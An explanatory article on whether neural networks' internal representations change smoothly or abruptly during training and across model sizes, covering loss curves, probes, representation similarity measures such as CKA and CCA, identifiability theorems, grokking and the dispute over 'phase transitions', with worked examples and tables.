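# Smooth outputs, changing features: do a neural network's internal representations change continuously as it trains and grows?

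## What does it mean for outputs or features to change smoothly?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. The network's average error usually falls smoothly over a training run, and it falls in a similarly regular way as networks get larger. What a network represents internally sometimes builds up at the same steady pace. But researchers who compare the insides of networks at different points in training, or at different sizes, have also found structure that appears within a short stretch, and structure that changes with no visible sign in the error curve. This matters in practice because the tools for looking inside a network generally work on one saved copy, and people want to rely on the results for later copies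 and larger models.

### Weights, features and the tools for finding them

The loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. An output curve plots a measure of what the model does, such as its loss, its accuracy or the probability it gives to the right answer, against training steps, data or model size.

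Loss curves are regular enough that researchers fit equations to them, called scaling laws. These are typically power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size or data cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that scaling curves for cross-entropy span more than seven orders of magnitude.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The numbers in this total, and those computed elsewhere in the network, are called activations. The pattern of activations that an input produces at a given layer is the model's representation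 of that input.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, adds the causal condition that pushing the activations along the direction should change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

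Features do not correspond neatly to neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use other tools to find them. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each pattern of activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, with no property chosen in advance. The entries are candidate features, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may play no causal part in the model. A circuit is the set of heads and neurons that together produce some behaviour. To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it, which means removing it or replacing its activation with an average, and see how much the behaviour degrades.

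### Small steps, fast changes

Gradient descent changes an ordinary network's weights a little at a time. The activations vary continuously with the weights, and so does the strength of any feature that researchers read from them. Nothing inside the network literally jumps during training, though the speed of change can differ.

One small step of plain gradient descent changes the loss *L* by about −η|∇*L*|² and the strength *f* of a feature by about −η(∇*f* · ∇*L*), where η is the step size and ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The feature's change therefore depends on how sensitive the feature is to the weights and whether the direction that lowers the loss also moves the feature, neither of which affects the change in loss. As a result, a feature can rise quickly while the loss falls slowly, or stay the same while the loss falls quickly.

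Comparisons across model sizes are different in kind because each model comes from its own training run. No series of small steps connects a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) to one with 13 billion, so "smooth" can only mean that a quantity follows a steady trend across the sizes people have trained.

### What a claim of abruptness has to state

A change is abrupt if it exceeds the measurement noise and happens mostly within a small, stated share of the range examined. To check a claim of abrupt change, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured, along which axis and at what spacing, how many runs they did, and how much noise there was across those runs. Any of these can create an apparent jump or hide a real one.

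In a well-known example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), even though overall test loss fell smoothly with size. Part of the reason is that accuracy gives no partial credit. If a model gets each of four digits right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴, so raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.8% to 13% to 66%. Wei and colleagues found that, in six tasks, cross-entropy improved among small models even though their scores were still close to chance. They did not think this explained every jump, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. Internal measures can mislead in the same way. A feature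 may strengthen gradually and still produce a jump in a probe's accuracy, or in the number of inputs on which a dictionary entry is active, because both depend on crossing a threshold.

The other problem with the addition figures is that the two larger models differ in size more than thirteenfold, with no model in between. The rise from 8% to 80% could therefore be sudden or gradual.

Training runs have the same problem at a finer grain. Many studies of training use Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. There are 154 checkpoints up to step 143,000, spaced 1,000 steps apart after a denser early stretch (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026). Later in the run, a change that takes 200 steps will look instantaneous, and one that appears and disappears between two checkpoints will not show up. Anyone who did not know that the step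 116,000 checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model is faulty could also mistake it for a sudden change.

The spacing between checkpoints can even affect which changes an analysis picks out. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracts "modes", patterns of change between checkpoints, and ranks them by their effect on behaviour. It compares the five leading modes at a spacing of 100 steps with the five from wider spacings, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets span the same space. The overlap was 0.85 at 200 steps, 0.74 at 500 and 0.53 at 1,000. Some disagreement is to be expected because the wider spacings also measure change over longer intervals, but anyone who has only the coarse checkpoints faces the same limitation.

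Noise comes mainly from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports results from ten configurations, each trained five times, on a task that shows grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, often suddenly, gets new examples right. The standard deviation of the grokking time across seeds was 8% of its average in the median configuration and 18% in the worst. If grokking happens at around step 50,000, then 8% is 4,000 steps, and averaging five curves that each rise abruptly will produce a gradual rise spread over thousands of steps.

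Relying on a single run is also risky. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a network with 12,000 parameters, rounding differences smaller than the last stored digit determined whether the network reached the general solution for a sixth of the seeds. The study recommends reporting rates over many seeds and treating a dramatic transition in one run "as a hypothesis to be refuted rather than a result". This advice applies to models of any size, although nobody knows whether large ones are this sensitive.

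### How the axis changes the verdict

Suppose a feature forms between steps 10,000 and 20,000 of a 143,000-step run. That is 7% of the steps. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so this change takes up the width of one doubling. An axis from step 1 to step 143,000 covers about 17.1 doublings, so the change fills 5.8% of it. If the plot starts at step 1,000 instead, the axis covers only 7.2 doublings and the same change fills 14%. The table adds an earlier and a later change for comparison.

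| Change takes place between steps | Share of raw steps | Share of log axis from step 1 | Share of log axis from step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 0.07% | 5.8% | not on the axis |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | 7.0% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 70,000 and 80,000 | 7.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis stretches early changes and squeezes late ones. The better axis depends on the use. Raw steps are the natural unit for deciding how often to save a checkpoint, while a logarithmic axis suits learning that slows down over time. A claim that a change is abrupt is hard to assess unless it specifies the axis and where the axis begins.

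There are more axes to choose from when comparing models of different sizes, and the distance between two models can depend on the axis. Wei and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla and Gopher, two language models that took similar amounts of computation to train, although Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. They are close together on an axis of training computation and far apart on an axis of parameter count. The choice of axis can also determine whether a change looks sudden or smooth. *LLM.int8()* (2022) reports that outlier features, a few activation dimensions with very large values, spread from 65% to 100% of a model's layers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the spread looks smooth when plotted against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. However, plotting a feature against the loss hides any speeding up or slowing down that the two share. A smooth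 line on such a plot therefore shows that the feature changes in step with the output, but doesn't show how fast either of them changes.

### Four combinations

Outputs and features can each change smoothly or abruptly, and all four combinations occur. Both change smoothly when outlier features are measured against perplexity. When induction heads form, features change abruptly while outputs stay nearly smooth. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, and Barez and colleagues describe them as forming in a narrow window of training, with only a small bump in the loss. In grokking, outputs change abruptly while features change smoothly, at least in networks that learn modular arithmetic, because the circuit for the general solution grows gradually during the long plateau before test accuracy jumps. Both changed abruptly in a model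 trained to fill in masked words, where attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared during a sharp drop in the loss.

A smooth output curve can be completely flat even while the model's internals change. For example, a model can make verbs agree with their subjects equally well at two checkpoints but use different attention heads to do it. Such a reorganisation, in which different components take over a function, can be quick or slow.

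### The dispute over "phase transition"

Many writers call an abrupt change in a network a phase transition. The term comes from physics, where a quantity such as density can jump when the temperature crosses a critical value. Wei and colleagues applied it to abilities that stay near chance in smaller models and rise well above chance in larger ones. Barez and colleagues use it even more loosely, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations, "without assuming that they change simultaneously or discontinuously", so a phase transition in their sense can be fast or slow.

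Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms in networks, based its programme on the idea that "phase transitions organize learning". If important circuits form in distinct episodes, researchers can work out where to look by finding those episodes. In its founding announcement, Timaeus treated the existence of such transitions as established but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common they were.

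A commenter under the announcement doubted what Timaeus took as established, at least for networks larger than toys. The commenter argued that S-shaped loss curves are easy to find, but that none of the known cases clearly meets the physicist's definition of a phase transition. A simpler explanation is that some behaviours need several parts at once. Suppose the output is a product *ab* of two weights and the target is 1. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent makes *a* grow at a rate proportional to (1 − *ab*)*b*, and *b* at a rate proportional to (1 − *ab*)*a*. Each weight grows slowly while the other is small, faster as the other grows, and slowly again as *ab* nears 1. The loss therefore stays almost flat, drops, and levels off, without a critical temperature or anything like one.

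In a reply in the same thread, a commenter distinguished dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones. In a dynamical transition, training lingers near one point where the slope of the loss is zero, then moves close to another. The commenter conceded that this kind has no agreed formal definition. A Bayesian transition doesn't involve a training run. Instead, as the number of examples grows, most of the probability over possible weights shifts suddenly from one region to another. The product example is clearly a dynamical transition. The commenter acknowledged that no one had yet established a Bayesian transition outside toy networks, but expected that they exist. The reply ended with a request that authors say whether they mean only an S-shaped curve or are also making a claim about mechanism, which needs its own evidence. That seems fair, since the same curve is compatible with either kind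 of transition.

The speed of these changes came up in a separate online exchange about the mathematical theory behind this programme. A defender supposed that most transitions happen over relatively few training steps. A critic replied that, freak cases aside, all the known ones seem to take a fairly high share of training in log steps, perhaps more than 5%, though this was an offhand estimate with a question mark attached. In a run of 143,000 steps, 5% of the logarithmic axis is a factor of 1.8, which could span steps 1,000 to 1,800, or 0.6% of the run, but could also span step 79,000 to the end, or 45% of the run. The defender and the critic could therefore both be right about the same early transition, because it can take few steps and still cover more than 5% of the logarithmic axis. The 5% threshold is also easy to pass, since any change that takes a full doubling of training exceeds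 it unless the run is longer than about a million steps.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) appears to contradict the critic. Hong and Hong looked for a transition on a linear axis rather than a logarithmic one. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, for 600 epochs and from five seeds, and sampled 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a generated word as correct if it occurred in the training text and incorrect otherwise. Several statistics shifted at around epochs 230 to 250, although the loss showed nothing unusual there. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed.

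Twenty epochs out of 600 is 3.3% of the run. On a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1, it is 1.3%, well under the critic's 5%. But the width of the transition depends on the statistic measured. Growth in the vocabulary of correct words accelerated between epochs 250 and 400, which is a quarter of the run and 7% of the logarithmic axis.

The statistic that Hong and Hong treat as their main indicator is also weak evidence of the reorganisation they infer from it. They counted the correct words in successive blocks of 21 and divided the variance of the counts by the mean, a ratio that equals 1 for rare, independent events. The ratio went from near 1 to below 1 for correct words, and the other way for incorrect words. But if each word is independently correct with probability *p*, the count has mean 21*p* and variance 21*p*(1 − *p*), so the ratio is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect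 ones. The two ratios therefore swap as *p* rises from near 0 to near 1, however slowly it rises. This does not explain some of the other results, in particular a brief return of the correct-word ratio towards 1 at epochs 230 to 250, but the sampling method may have made these changes look more abrupt. Hong and Hong describe it as greedy, meaning that the model always prints its most probable next character, so a slight shift in probabilities can turn one word into another.

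All of these statistics describe text that the model produced. Hong and Hong sometimes call the event an internal restructuring, but they measured no activations. They found that one output curve stays smooth while several others bend within the same run. They list the link to internal representations as an open question and leave it to future work to check whether hidden states and attention patterns also change at epochs 230 to 250.

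## Why do a model's outputs not determine its internal features?

Hong and Hong inferred an internal restructuring from generated text alone. This is risky because many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and a feature can lie along a different direction in each. A loss curve carries less information than the outputs because it is an average, so two checkpoints can have the same loss but predict different words correctly.

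### A feature that rotates while the output stays still

Suppose a tiny network receives a number *s* and has to output the same number. It stores *s* in two hidden activations, *h* = *s*(cos θ, sin θ), where θ is an angle set by the weights. To produce the output, it multiplies the first activation by cos θ and the second by sin θ, then adds the results. This gives *s*cos²θ + *s*sin²θ = *s*, so the loss is zero at every θ.

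Suppose we fit a probe when θ is 0 and the whole signal is in the first activation. The probe then uses only the first activation. If θ later changes and we don't refit the probe, it returns *s* cos θ, which is half the signal at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Someone relying on the probe at 90 degrees would conclude that the network had lost the feature, even though the network still depends on it for a perfect output. A probe refitted at the new angle recovers *s* exactly.

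The angle could change gradually over a whole training run or sharply within a few steps, and the output curve would be flat in both cases.

Like rotation, storing *s* at ten times the length and reading it with weights a tenth as large leaves the output unchanged. In general, if one linear layer with weights *W*₁ feeds another with weights *W*₂, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the product *W*₂*W*₁ the same for any invertible matrix *Q*. Nonlinear neurons rule out many of these changes, but swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, still never affects the output.

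### When a rotation counts as a change

Researchers often compare two representations with a similarity score instead of a probe. They run the same inputs through both networks, or both checkpoints, and calculate how well the two sets of activations match. Each score is designed to ignore certain differences, and the two most common scores ignore rotation.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each representation such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this, keeping each new pair of directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations is 1 if some invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average activation pattern from each network's activations, tabulates the dot products between the patterns for every pair of inputs,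 and measures the angle between the two networks' tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for neural networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists it among the most widely used measures. Rotations and reflections don't change CKA because they preserve dot products, and uniform rescaling doesn't change it either, but stretching some directions more than others does.

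Suppose one network stores two unrelated signals of equal strength along two axes, and another stores the same signals with the first one ten times larger. CCA gives a score of 1, while linear CKA, the simplest version of CKA, gives 101/(√2 × √10,001), or about 0.71.

| Change to the representation | Frozen linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Can lose the feature entirely | Recovers it | 1 | 1 |
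| Same stretch in all directions | Reads it at the wrong scale | Recovers it | 1 | 1 |
| Different stretch in different directions | Can misread it | Recovers it | Below 1 | 1 |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good similarity measure should change when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the scale of a direction affects what a network learns next. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most. A score that ignores stretching can't distinguish two networks that match only in those directions from two that match only in the directions of least variation. Also, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally send any set of activation patterns to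 any other, so CCA gives a perfect score even to representations that have nothing in common.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue more generally that whether two representations count as the same depends on how flexible the model reading them is. A frozen probe has no flexibility, a refitted linear probe has some, and a refitted nonlinear network has more. They also distinguish between holding the same information about a task and holding the same information about the input. Sharing information about the input implies sharing information about the task, but the reverse isn't true, because two networks can do equally well at a task after discarding different irrelevant details. Shared task information can be tested by stitching the networks together, which means feeding the early layers of one into the late layers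 of the other through a small trained connector. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test has to succeed in both directions, since a connector can discard information but can't restore it.

A rotation reorganises a model's features, because it changes which directions carry the function, but neither CCA nor CKA can detect it. A CKA score of 1 between two checkpoints is therefore no evidence that a probe fitted on the earlier one will work on the later one without refitting. If the probe scores poorly, the information may still be present in different directions.

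### What identical outputs guarantee

In one case, outputs do determine features, up to the differences that CCA ignores. At its last layer, a language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector *f*(*x*). It also has a vector *g*(*y*) for every token *y*, where a token is a word or part of a word. The dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that the outputs of models of this kind determine their representations up to a linear transformation.

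The theorem compares two models whose final layers have the same number of dimensions, *M*. Suppose both models give every token the same probability after every text. Suppose also that, in each model, the vectors *f*(*x*) span all *M* dimensions, and so do the differences between the token vectors (the diversity condition). Then there is an invertible matrix *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*) for every text *x*, where the prime marks the second model.

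The proof compares each token with a reference token *y*₀. The logarithm of *p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*(*y*₀|*x*) equals *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)). Let *G* be the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) for *M* other tokens, chosen so that these vectors are linearly independent. If a second model, marked with primes, gives the same probabilities, then *G*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *G*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). Multiplying both sides by the inverse of *G*ᵀ gives *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where *A* = (*G*ᵀ)⁻¹*G*′ᵀ. The diversity condition requires more tokens than dimensions. A model such as GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

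So if a linear probe can read a property from the final layer of one model, a refitted linear probe can read it from the other. If the probe is frozen instead of refitted, it may fail on the other model, because *A* can be a rotation like the one in the example.

The theorem covers only the last layer. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends it to earlier layers, provided that the layers after them stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + λ. The earlier representations then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2λ + λ²). This bound is zero when λ is zero but grows quickly, to 0.14 times the constant at λ = 0.01 and 0.46 times at λ = 0.1. No λ satisfies the condition if a later layer discards information, because that layer shrinks some distances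 to zero. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but point out that several common training techniques push networks towards it.

### What nearly identical outputs guarantee

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and neither do two checkpoints whose weights differ in ways that affect the predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the answer depends on how one measures closeness.

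Nielsen and colleagues began with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models assign, weighted by the first model's probabilities. If the first model were the true source of the data, the KL divergence would equal the second model's excess loss. They proved that two models can have a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map relates their final representations.

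The proof constructs such pairs. In the first model, the label vectors *g*(*y*) are like the spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, with a cluster of inputs around each spoke. Shuffling the labels among the spokes and moving each cluster to its label's new spoke, at the same angle to it as before, gives the second model. Every input is still closest to the same label's spoke, so the top prediction doesn't change. But the clusters have new neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear map can restore the old arrangement.

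The two models disagree only about the labels that come second, third and so on. Lengthening the spokes makes these disagreements negligible. Suppose the runner-up's logit trails the winner's by ρ/2. Its probability is then 22% of the winner's when ρ is 3, but only 0.01% when ρ is 18. Meanwhile the clusters of inputs stay exactly where they were. Nielsen and colleagues calculated the result for one such series of pairs:

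| Length of label vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls almost ten-thousandfold, while the correlation stays near 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the representations are linearly equivalent. So if each input has only one correct label, two models can both have a loss close to zero and have unrelated representations. In language, many texts have several plausible continuations, so the loss never gets near zero. But only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens are plausible at any one point, and two models can assign different probabilities to the rest with almost no effect on the loss.

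Something similar happens without anyone constructing it. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final representation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in a retrained copy it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This pair shows that models with nearly equal losses can have different representations, but their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, higher than in the top row of the table. The two-dimensional layer also makes clusters more likely to change neighbours than in a normal network, because each cluster in a circle has room for only two.

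Nielsen and colleagues also proved that models with sufficiently similar outputs must have similar representations, if the outputs are compared using a stricter distance. This distance is based on how much the differences in the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, a change from one in a billion to one in a million counts about as much as a change from one in a thousand to one, so disagreements about unlikely labels still affect the distance. If the distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity after suitable alignment is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak in practice because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The distance between the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. In tests on synthetic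 data, though, the distance and the dissimilarity tended to fall together even where the bound was uninformative, and both were lower in wider networks.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a simpler distance also works, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. It also shows when a small KL divergence is enough. If neither model ever gives any label a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared logit distance of more than 2,000. The paper also shows that no proof could improve the dependence on τ by much.

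They tested the practical consequences with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. In one experiment, the teacher learned to classify pictures of birds into 33 classes and also to represent an attribute, such as the colour of the crest, which had 33 possible values. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but linear probes fitted to their representations identified the attribute barely more often than chance (3%). The best student trained to match the teacher's logits instead came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attribute, though it was somewhat worse at naming the class.

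This experiment is evidence that matching accuracy does not preserve features in networks that people actually train. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence, because the students trained to match logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore be that the KL students copied the teacher's outputs less closely.

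### Moving through equivalent solutions

Comparing two separate models doesn't show whether a network could move from one representation to the other while its outputs stay the same. In the rotation example it could, because the solutions form a circle. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the full set of equivalent solutions for two-layer linear networks with at least as many hidden neurons as the smaller of the input and output layers. These networks compute *W*₂*W*₁*x* and are trained to minimize squared error.

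Most of this set places hardly any restriction on the hidden layer. One of Braun and colleagues' tasks links items to their positions in a hierarchy, much as one might classify animals. They found a solution in which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. This solution performs the task perfectly, but the similarities between its representations have nothing to do with the hierarchy.

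They then took a random walk through the set, changing both layers continuously while keeping the output fixed. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of the walk soon failed, as the frozen probe did, though this network's hidden layer has many more directions in which to turn. Braun and colleagues compare this to representational drift in brains, in which the neurons that respond to a stimulus change over weeks although the animal's behaviour stays the same.

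Among solutions that keep the network's hidden activations and output weights as small as possible overall, the hidden representation is unique except for rotations and reflections. The similarities between items then depend only on the training data. Moving between these solutions doesn't change a similarity score based on dot products, but a frozen decoder can still fail because the representation can rotate or reflect.

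Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network towards the constrained solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because those two depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁ and not on the individual layers. To see why weight noise matters, suppose the two-neuron network stores the signal along a vector *u* and reads it with a vector *v*, where *u*·*v* = 1 so that the output is correct. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight gives an expected squared error of *s*²(σ²|*u*|² + σ²|*v*|² + 2σ⁴), since noise in each vector is multiplied by the length of the other. Given that *u*·*v* = 1, the sum |*u*|² + |*v*|² is smallest when *u* and *v* are the same vector of length 1. Robustness to weight noise therefore rules out lopsided solutions, such as storing the signal at ten times the length,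 but it does not restrict the angle θ.

The internal features of networks with nonlinear neurons can also change without changing the outputs, although nobody has fully described which sets of weights give the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted digit for every training image stayed the same, though its probabilities were allowed to change. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

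These results show only what is possible. Braun and colleagues assume no learning algorithm, and they produced the elephants by explicitly optimising for them. Nielsen and colleagues built their near-zero KL pairs by hand, and their trained examples compare separate training runs. Ordinary training may well favour a small part of the set of solutions. Braun and colleagues mention evidence that gradient descent has such a bias, which would fit with the similarities that researchers often find between separately trained networks. The theorems mean that we can't deduce stable features from stable outputs, but they don't establish that features in a given training run are unstable.

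### How far a falling loss lets the weights move

Within a single run, the loss curve does constrain the features to some extent, because the same gradient drives both. The constraint is easiest to derive for gradient flow, which is idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights *w* follow d*w*/d*t* = −∇*L*, so they move at speed |∇*L*| and the loss falls at rate |∇*L*|². The speed of the weights is therefore the square root of the rate at which the loss falls.

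To get the distance travelled in a time *T*, add up the speed over that time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of |∇*L*| is at most √*T* times the square root of the integral of |∇*L*|². The second integral is just the total drop in the loss, Δ*L*. This gives

distance travelled by the weights ≤ √(*T*Δ*L*).

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses this argument in a proof about networks whose weights barely move. *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows* (Santambrogio, 2016) derives the same square-root dependence on time in a more general setting. If the loss falls by 0.01 over 100 units of time, the weights can travel a distance of at most √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.001, 100 units of time is 100,000 steps.

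A feature's strength can change by at most this distance multiplied by the feature's sensitivity, which is the largest slope of the feature with respect to the weights anywhere along the path. In the rotation example, changing θ turns both the storing vector and the reading vector, so a turn of φ radians takes a distance of √2 × φ. A distance of 1 allows a turn of about 40 degrees, after which the frozen probe would still read 76% of the signal. A turn of 90 degrees would need a distance of 2.2, so the loss would have to fall by at least 0.049 over the same period.

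These are upper limits. If the loss had no other terms, gradient flow would not turn θ at all, because the loss has no slope in that direction.

Under gradient flow, the bound rules out any drift in features while the loss is exactly constant, because the weights are not moving. If the loss falls at a steady rate, the weights move at a steady speed, so a feature can change suddenly only if it briefly becomes much more sensitive to the weights or the weights change direction. But the limit is loose when learning is slow, because it depends on the square root of the rate at which the loss falls. When the loss falls a hundred times more slowly, the weights can still move at a tenth of the speed.

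Real training differs from gradient flow in several ways, and its finite step size is the least serious. If each step lowers the loss by at least half of what the slope predicts, the same argument limits the total distance to √(2*T*Δ*L*). Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, prove the stronger result that the total distance stays finite however long training lasts. These results require extra conditions, such as the squared slope always being at least some fixed multiple of the remaining excess loss. Nothing guarantees that the loss of a large neural network meets these conditions.

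Noise is a bigger problem, because differences between the batches of examples move the weights even where the average loss is flat. If noise shifts the weights by 0.001 per step in random directions, they will typically end up a distance of about 1 from where they started after a million steps, without any drop in the loss. This drift happens in directions that are flat only on average, where a change helps with some examples and hurts with others. It doesn't happen in the rotation example, because the angle makes no difference to the loss on *any* input, so no batch's gradient pushes along it.

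The bound also fails with momentum, which most training uses. The optimiser moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so they keep moving for a while after the gradient has become small, and can move in a direction that raises the loss. Gupta and colleagues have to treat one standard form of momentum separately for this reason. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, moves them whether or not this lowers the loss.

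Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a standard choice for language models, break it most thoroughly. They divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so weights with tiny gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. In a model with a billion weights, moving each by 0.0001 in one step gives a total distance of √(10⁹) × 0.0001, or about 3.2. That is about three times the maximum distance under gradient flow over 100 units of time in the earlier calculation, and the loss need not fall by any particular amount for the weights to move this far.

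The rescaling also lets noise from batches turn the feature, which such noise could not do in the rotation example. If the targets are slightly noisy, the gradients never quite vanish. Each batch's gradient then points along the feature's own direction, (cos θ, sin θ), so a step along it would lengthen or shorten the stored signal without turning it. Dividing the two components by their usual sizes makes them about equal, so the actual step points along a diagonal and turns the feature unless it already lies along a diagonal or an axis. The loss still does not depend on the angle, so only a comparison of the activations at successive checkpoints can show how far the feature has turned.

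## How can many abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss curve?

Even when a change inside a model affects its outputs, the change can be invisible in the loss curve because the loss is an average over many predictions. If individual predictions improve suddenly but at different times, the average falls smoothly.

### Averaging many steps

Suppose the loss on each token in a test set stays high while the model can't predict the token, falls over a short stretch of training, then stays low. At any moment, the loss on most tokens is flat, and only the tokens whose loss is falling lower the average. The slope of the average loss curve therefore depends on how many tokens have a falling loss at that moment. If that number changes gradually, the curve is smooth, even if each individual drop is steep.

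In the extreme case, each token's loss drops from 5 to 0 in a single step. If the share of tokens not yet learned at step *a* is *a*^(−0.5), then 10% remain at step 100 and 1% at step 10,000. The average loss follows the power law 5*a*^(−0.5), which gives 0.5 and 0.05 at those steps, even though no single token's loss follows a power law.

The curve looks smoother with more tokens. Between steps 100 and 110, about 4,650 tokens in a million flip. If they flip independently, this number varies randomly by about its square root, 68, or 1.5%. With only 1,000 tokens, fewer than five flip in the same interval and the variation is 46%, so the curve descends in visible jumps. Late in training, the curve for a million tokens also shows these jumps if the interval is short.

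| Tokens in the test set | Steps | Expected flips | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 to 110 | 4,650 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 to 110 | 4.65 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 to 10,010 | 5 | 45% |
| 1,000,000, flipping in groups of 100 | 100 to 110 | 4,650 | 15% |

The last row is there because real tokens do not flip independently. A model that learns to close brackets gets better at predicting many closing brackets at once. The overall curve shows a jump when one change affects a large enough share of the tokens.

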